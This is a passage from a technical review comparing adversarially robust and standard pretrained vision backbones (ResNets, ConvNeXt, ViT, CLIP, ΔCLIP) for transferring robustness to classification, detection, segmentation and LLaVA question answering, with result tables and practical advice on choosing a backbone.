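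Their explanation is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best suppressed early. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two parts with roughly equal numbers of parameters and adversarially trained one part at a time. Training the early part gave 38.56% robust accuracy, compared with only 9.88% for the late part. But most of a ResNet-50's parameters are in its last few blocks, so the early part contains at least 13 of the 16 blocks, and the test favours it by giving adversarial training many more layers to change.

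Moving computation from the detection modules to the backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attack from 32.4 to 33.3 and its clean AP50 from 55.4 to 56.5, at about the same speed. All three detectors remained poor at finding small objects under attack, with AP between 5 and 9.

### Adversarial training for segmentation

Croce and colleagues use a similarly simple recipe called PIR-AT. They start the backbone from an ℓ∞-robust ImageNet classifier and the decoder from random weights, then adversarially train both with perturbations of up to 4/255. They generate the training attacks with ordinary cross-entropy because their new losses brought no improvement there.

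The table compares this with the same training from a standard backbone. It gives mIoU in percent, and the attack is SEA. The ADE20K rows marked ViT-S use Segmenter, a transformer-based segmentation network, and the others use UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone.

| Dataset and backbone start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
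| VOC, robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| VOC, standard | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| VOC, standard | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| VOC, robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| VOC, standard | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |
| ADE20K, standard | 5 | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| ADE20K, robust | 5 | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| ADE20K ViT-S, standard | 5 | 128 | 26.8 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
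| ADE20K ViT-S, robust | 5 | 32 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| ADE20K ViT-S, robust | 5 | 128 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 |

Starting from a robust backbone instead of a standard one makes the biggest difference when adversarial training is short and uses a weak attack. With two attack steps and 50 epochs on VOC, a network that starts from a standard backbone segments clean images well but gains no useful robustness, while one that starts from a robust backbone reaches 60.8% at 4/255.

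With five attack steps, starting from a robust backbone instead of a standard one adds 5.9 points on VOC for the same number of epochs. The standard backbone catches up if it trains six times as long, which suggests that on this dataset the robust backbone saves computation without raising the best achievable result. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from a robust backbone give higher mIoU under attack than 128 from a standard one. Without a longer run from the standard backbone, we can't tell whether it would catch up there too.

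Results for standard backbones are less encouraging in detection. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a detector from a standard backbone for ten times the usual length, and its robustness levelled off well below that of a detector trained from a robust backbone for the usual length.

These savings exclude the computation used for adversarial pretraining, which matters only if no suitable robust backbone is available to download. The "free" training that Li and colleagues used reduces computation further. It took about a tenth of the computation of ten-step PGD training and performed about as well under the class attack (32.2 versus 32.4 AP50).

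Li and colleagues also tried panoptic segmentation, which combines the instance and semantic tasks. On COCO, their network scored 20.6 for panoptic quality under attack at 4/255, compared with a published 15.9 for an earlier adversarially trained network of the same design. The earlier figure came from a weaker attack, so the true gap may be larger. But they didn't train a matching network from a standard backbone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the robust backbone.

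## Does the advantage hold for larger and newer pretrained models?

Robust ImageNet models probably no longer have an advantage in clean accuracy over standard backbones trained on far more data. Adversarial pretraining still improves robust accuracy, most clearly when most of the network stays frozen. After long adversarial fine-tuning, however, a standard backbone pretrained on more images can be more robust. The highest transferred robustness so far comes from adversarial pretraining on about a billion captioned web images.

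Some newer standard backbones are trained on far more images than ImageNet-1k (the usual 1,000-class ImageNet) contains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists 1.2 million images for ImageNet-1k, compared with 142 million for LVD-142M and 22 billion for WebLI, two datasets used to train such backbones.

### Clean accuracy against newer standard backbones

Because CLIP models learn from captions, they can classify images without any training on the new task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the model picks the text whose features best match the image's. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested standard CLIP models this way on eight of the twelve datasets that Salman and colleagues used in 2020. OpenAI trained the first CLIP model on 400 million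 image-text pairs, and OpenCLIP is an open counterpart trained on another 400 million. The table compares the CLIP models' clean accuracies (%) with those of linear probing on the best robust ResNets.

| Dataset | Robust ResNet, linear probing | OpenAI CLIP-L, zero-shot | OpenCLIP-L, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.24 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
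| Caltech-101 | 92.54 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Cars | 51.35 | 77.9 | 89.6 |
| DTD | 70.38 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Flowers | 92.05 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Pets | 92.08 | 93.2 | 91.9 |

The comparison strongly favours the ResNets, because their heads were trained on labelled images from each dataset, while CLIP classified zero-shot. CLIP still wins by a wide margin on Cars and roughly ties on CIFAR-10 and Pets. The CIFAR-10 result is notable because robust ResNets had their biggest advantage on small images. CLIP is behind on the other five datasets, but that may be because it didn't use the labels, so those results don't show that the ResNets' features are better.

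With full fine-tuning, the comparison instead puts the standard model at a disadvantage. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* adversarially fine-tuned a standard ConvNeXt on Caltech-256, gradually increasing the perturbation budget. Adversarial fine-tuning normally lowers clean accuracy, yet this network reached 89.41% on clean images, compared with 87.92% for the best robust ResNet from 2020, which was fine-tuned on clean images alone. The 1.5-point lead is approximate because the two studies may have split the dataset differently, but the ConvNeXt would probably do no worse if it were also fine-tuned on clean images alone.

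Adversarially pretraining a newer architecture doesn't seem to restore the advantage. When Hua and colleagues fully fine-tuned a robust Swin-B on clean images, it scored 98.66% on CIFAR-10 and 87.89% on Caltech-256, nearly the same as the best robust ResNets from 2020 (98.70% and 87.92%).

These results don't show that adversarial pretraining itself has stopped helping clean accuracy, because the newer standard models also differ from the robust ResNets in data, size, architecture and training recipe. Hua and colleagues had both a standard and a robust Swin-B but fine-tuned only the robust one on clean images. The missing experiment would pretrain the same transformer twice on the same images, with and without attacks, then train a linear head on clean images for each. Testing DINOv3 (Meta's self-supervised backbone) and SigLIP 2 (Google's image-text model) under the same protocol would show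 how much the choice of backbone matters in practice.

### Forty backbones under attack

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is the broadest comparison for robust accuracy. It covers 40 backbones, five of them robust, with 5 to 90 million parameters each, and six datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. It trains with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Linear probing lasted 50 epochs, and full fine-tuning lasted either 5 or 50.

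The study bases its main ranking on Borda scores. It ranks all 80 pairings of backbone and loss within each of 30 combinations of dataset and test condition (clean images, common corruptions and attacks in three norms). In each combination, a pairing earns roughly one point for every pairing it ranks above.

Robust backbones take the top eight places in the linear-probing ranking. The highest-ranked is DeiT-S, a transformer with 25 to 30 million parameters, which beats standard models three times its size that were trained on much more data. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, however, the best robust backbone ranks ninth, and a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k ranks first.

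Borda scores have a serious flaw here, because they can reward a network for guessing. EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, ranks tenth for linear probing, just below the eight robust entries, with an average accuracy of 1.8%, which is what guessing would give on these six datasets. A network that gives every image the same answer scores about 0.5% on the 196 classes of Cars with or without an attack, because the attack can't change its answer. A standard backbone that classifies most clean images correctly but drops to 0% under attack scores lower than a guessing network in three of the five conditions.

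The study also publishes sums of accuracies, and dividing these by 30 gives averages. The robust DeiT-S still has the highest average accuracy in linear probing, at 30.4%, but three large standard models follow at 26% to 27%, and the other robust entries rank between 5th and 68th.

The average has the opposite weakness, because two of the five conditions involve no attack. A backbone that fails under every attack could in principle still score 40%. Hua and colleagues never reached 2% robust accuracy with linear probing on a standard backbone, so the standard models' 27% probably comes almost entirely from clean and corrupted images. If so, the robust DeiT-S probably leads by more than three points under attack. With full fine-tuning, however, the winning ConvNeXt-B averages 66.0%, so it must average at least 43% under attack even if it is perfect on clean and corrupted images.

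### Same architecture, same dataset

The study includes a standard ImageNet-1k version of each robust architecture, so its published tables also allow a closer comparison. The table below gives average accuracy (%) over all datasets and conditions, using the better of the two losses for each backbone.

| Backbone | Full fine-tuning: standard | Full fine-tuning: robust | Linear probing: standard | Linear probing: robust |
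|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | 55.4 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 49.0 | 14.6 | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| DeiT-S | 28.0 | 44.0 | 9.9 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 | 30.9 | 14.5 | 5.8 |

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the robust version is far ahead for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, about level for the two ConvNeXts, and far behind for ViT-B. These pairs aren't perfectly matched, since different groups trained the standard and robust versions with different recipes, but they help separate the effect of robustness from the effect of data. For ConvNeXt-B, adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1k adds 0.7 points, while standard pretraining on ImageNet-22k adds 11.3. The robust ConvNeXt-B's ninth place is therefore due more to its smaller pretraining set than to any harm from adversarial training.

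After five epochs of full fine-tuning, robust backbones take the first four places by Borda score. However, the robust version has higher average accuracy in only two of the five pairs (ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50), so the advantage of robust pretraining in short runs is less certain than the ranking suggests.

Some of the low scores probably reflect unfinished training. The study updated the weights once per 1,042 images, and Flowers has only 1,020 training images, so a 5-epoch run makes about five updates and a 50-epoch run about fifty. It is hard to explain otherwise why a robust ViT-B averages 5.8% under linear probing, when Hua and colleagues got 79.35% clean and 48.22% robust accuracy from adversarial linear probing of a robust ViT-B on Caltech-256. They used a different checkpoint and dataset, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The linear-probing table may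 mainly show which features a head can learn to use quickly. The study also gave each configuration the same 140 minutes of compute to search for good settings, so it tried fewer settings for large models.

This matters for the study's conclusion that robust pretraining has limited benefits in larger models. Going from medium to large backbones raised the average Borda score by 12% for robust pretraining and 43% for standard supervised pretraining. But the study had only two large robust backbones, and one was the ViT-B that did badly. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, the robust score rose by 32%, compared with 13% for the standard versions also trained on ImageNet-1k.

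A second conclusion is that robust backbones do better when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best result from a robust backbone came from switching losses. However, all five robust backbones had been pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which generally did better across the benchmark.

### CLIP as a starting point

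Pretraining on more data doesn't always give a better starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues repeated their ViT-B experiments with CLIP weights trained on about two billion image-text pairs. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 after adversarial full fine-tuning.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet-1k | 50.45 | 25.91 |
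| Standard, CLIP | 45.26 | 5.29 |
| Robust, ImageNet-1k | 51.62 | 36.68 |

Across their six fine-tuning methods and two datasets, CLIP was less robust than the standard ImageNet model in 9 of 12 cases and less robust than the robust ImageNet model in all 12. They conclude that a smaller robust model is a better choice than a larger non-robust one.

Many of the CLIP runs failed to learn the task. With LoRA on Caltech-256, the network scored 4.86% both with and without an attack, as it would if it gave every image the same answer. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP's features are unsuitable for robust classification.

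Raising the perturbation budget gradually during fine-tuning reverses the comparison between the two standard models. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, a CLIP ViT fine-tuned this way to a budget of 4/255 averaged 39.1% robust accuracy over five datasets, against 22.7% for a standard ViT pretrained on labelled images. The CLIP version of ConvNeXt averaged 49.1%, and the labelled-image version 45.7%. Robust pretraining still gave higher robust accuracy where the comparison is available. On Aircraft, a robust ConvNeXt pretrained only on ImageNet-1k reached 62.0% with a fixed budget, while the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 50.7%.

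Architecture also seems to matter for CLIP. In the 50-epoch results of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a CLIP ConvNeXt-B ranks second of the 80 configurations, with an average accuracy of 64.7%. A CLIP ViT-B trained on the same two billion pairs averages 42.8%, about the same as the standard ImageNet-1k ViT-B. Hua and colleagues tested CLIP only with a ViT.

### Adversarial pretraining on web images

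These comparisons treat robust training and more data as alternatives, but a developer can combine them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarially training models with up to a billion parameters on about a billion images. The paper measures robustness on ImageNet itself, so its scores don't show how well that robustness transfers. *Double Visual Defense*, which has the same first author, tests models on new tasks.

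Its model, ΔCLIP, learns from captions under attack. For an image $x_i$ with caption $t_i$, let $f$ and $g$ be the image and text encoders. The model's probability for the correct caption, among all captions $t_k$ in the batch, is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

where τ is a learned scale. The loss is $-\log p_i$ plus a matching term that picks the right image for each caption. The attacker chooses the changes δ to increase this loss, and training adjusts the image encoder to reduce it. The text encoder stays frozen.

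Suppose τ is 0.05 and the only captions are "a beagle" and "a basset hound". If a beagle photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the first and 0.25 with the second, the correct caption gets a probability of 73%. An attack that lowers the first cosine by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 makes "a basset hound" the more likely caption. Adversarial pretraining trains the encoder to resist such shifts for any caption in the data, not just for 1,000 fixed classes.

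The next table gives zero-shot clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255, in percent. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with 100 steps each. FARE, an earlier method, adversarially fine-tunes an already trained OpenAI CLIP model for a short time on ImageNet images.

| Dataset | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
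| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2 / 16.3 | 78.1 / 43.8 |
| Caltech-101 | 84.7 / 64.0 | 85.1 / 80.4 |
| Cars | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 43.8 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 45.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
| Flowers | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| Pets | 87.1 / 50.8 | 92.1 / 78.6 |
| Average | 56.6 / 23.8 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

An OpenAI CLIP model without any adversarial training scored 0% under attack on all nine datasets. Neither model in the table was trained on any of these tasks, so all the robustness shown carried over from earlier training. The 88.0% on Cars is higher than the 74.1% that the CLIP ConvNeXt reached after adversarial fine-tuning on Cars itself, although the two studies used different attacks. On Aircraft, however, ΔCLIP's 30.4% is only half of what a robust ConvNeXt reached after adversarial fine-tuning. This difference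 may be because web captions name car models more often than aircraft variants.

Despite its training on a billion web images, ΔCLIP does poorly on EuroSAT, a dataset with ten classes of land use. Under attack it scores below random guessing, and its clean accuracy is about 25 points lower than the OpenAI model's.

ΔCLIP's average clean accuracy of 73.0% is close to that of the OpenAI and OpenCLIP models (72.7% and 73.4%). But ΔCLIP is a larger network, uses higher-resolution images, and was trained on more data with extra machine-written captions. A standard model with all those advantages might have scored higher, but *Double Visual Defense* doesn't include one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether robust training lowered clean accuracy.

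### Robust encoders inside language models

Wang and colleagues also used ΔCLIP as the vision encoder of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and trained this version on clean images only. On the VQAv2 question-answering dataset, it scored 59.6% under attack at 4/255, compared with 30.5% with FARE's encoder and 0.3% with OpenAI's. On clean images, it scored 74.8%, compared with 71.5% with OpenAI's encoder.

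That clean advantage disappears against a better baseline. At ΔCLIP's resolution of 336 × 336 pixels, OpenAI's encoder beat ΔCLIP on all seven clean benchmarks in the paper, usually by one or two points. ΔCLIP is larger and was trained on more data, so adversarial pretraining probably lowers clean performance somewhat here.

Adding adversarial training during LLaVA's instruction tuning raised robust VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. When the same training started from an ordinary CLIP encoder instead of a robust one, the model collapsed completely. Image classifiers show a milder version of this pattern. Adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed budget often fails when it starts from a standard pretrained model.

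A 2026 successor, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argues that earlier defences limited their robustness by keeping the new encoder's features close to CLIP's original ones. It proposes a test to predict, before the full language model is trained, which robust encoders will transfer well.

### The cost, and which backbone to choose

Adversarial pretraining at this scale is practical only with shortcuts. Wang and colleagues estimate that training their largest AdvXL model with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times the compute of the previous best robust ImageNet model. They reduced this to about 12 times by using a weaker attack and smaller images for most of the training. These images were 84 × 84 pixels, which the transformer splits into 36 patches instead of the 256 in a 224 × 224 image. A short final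 phase used larger images and a stronger attack. In a smaller test on ImageNet, pretraining at 112 × 112 pixels cut compute by three-quarters but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

ΔCLIP used a similar schedule, with about 5.1 billion training samples at low resolution and 640 million at higher resolutions. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Other teams don't have to pretrain AdvXL themselves, since Wang and colleagues have put its weights online.

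The largest AdvXL network is free to download, but it has about a billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as a ResNet-50, so adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. Such a large robust backbone therefore makes the most sense when only a head needs training, on clean images. ΔCLIP's zero-shot results suggest how much robustness a frozen backbone of this kind could transfer to downstream tasks, although Wang and colleagues didn't test linear probing.

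If only clean accuracy matters, a large standard backbone is a sensible starting point. If attacks matter and there is enough compute for long adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k is worth comparing with a robust one, using TRADES for both. With less compute, a robust backbone is the safer choice, and one pretrained on web images looks better than one pretrained on ImageNet-1k if the task resembles ordinary web photographs. For satellite images or medical scans, ΔCLIP's 5% on EuroSAT is a good reason to attack the model on a few hundred of the new images before building on it.
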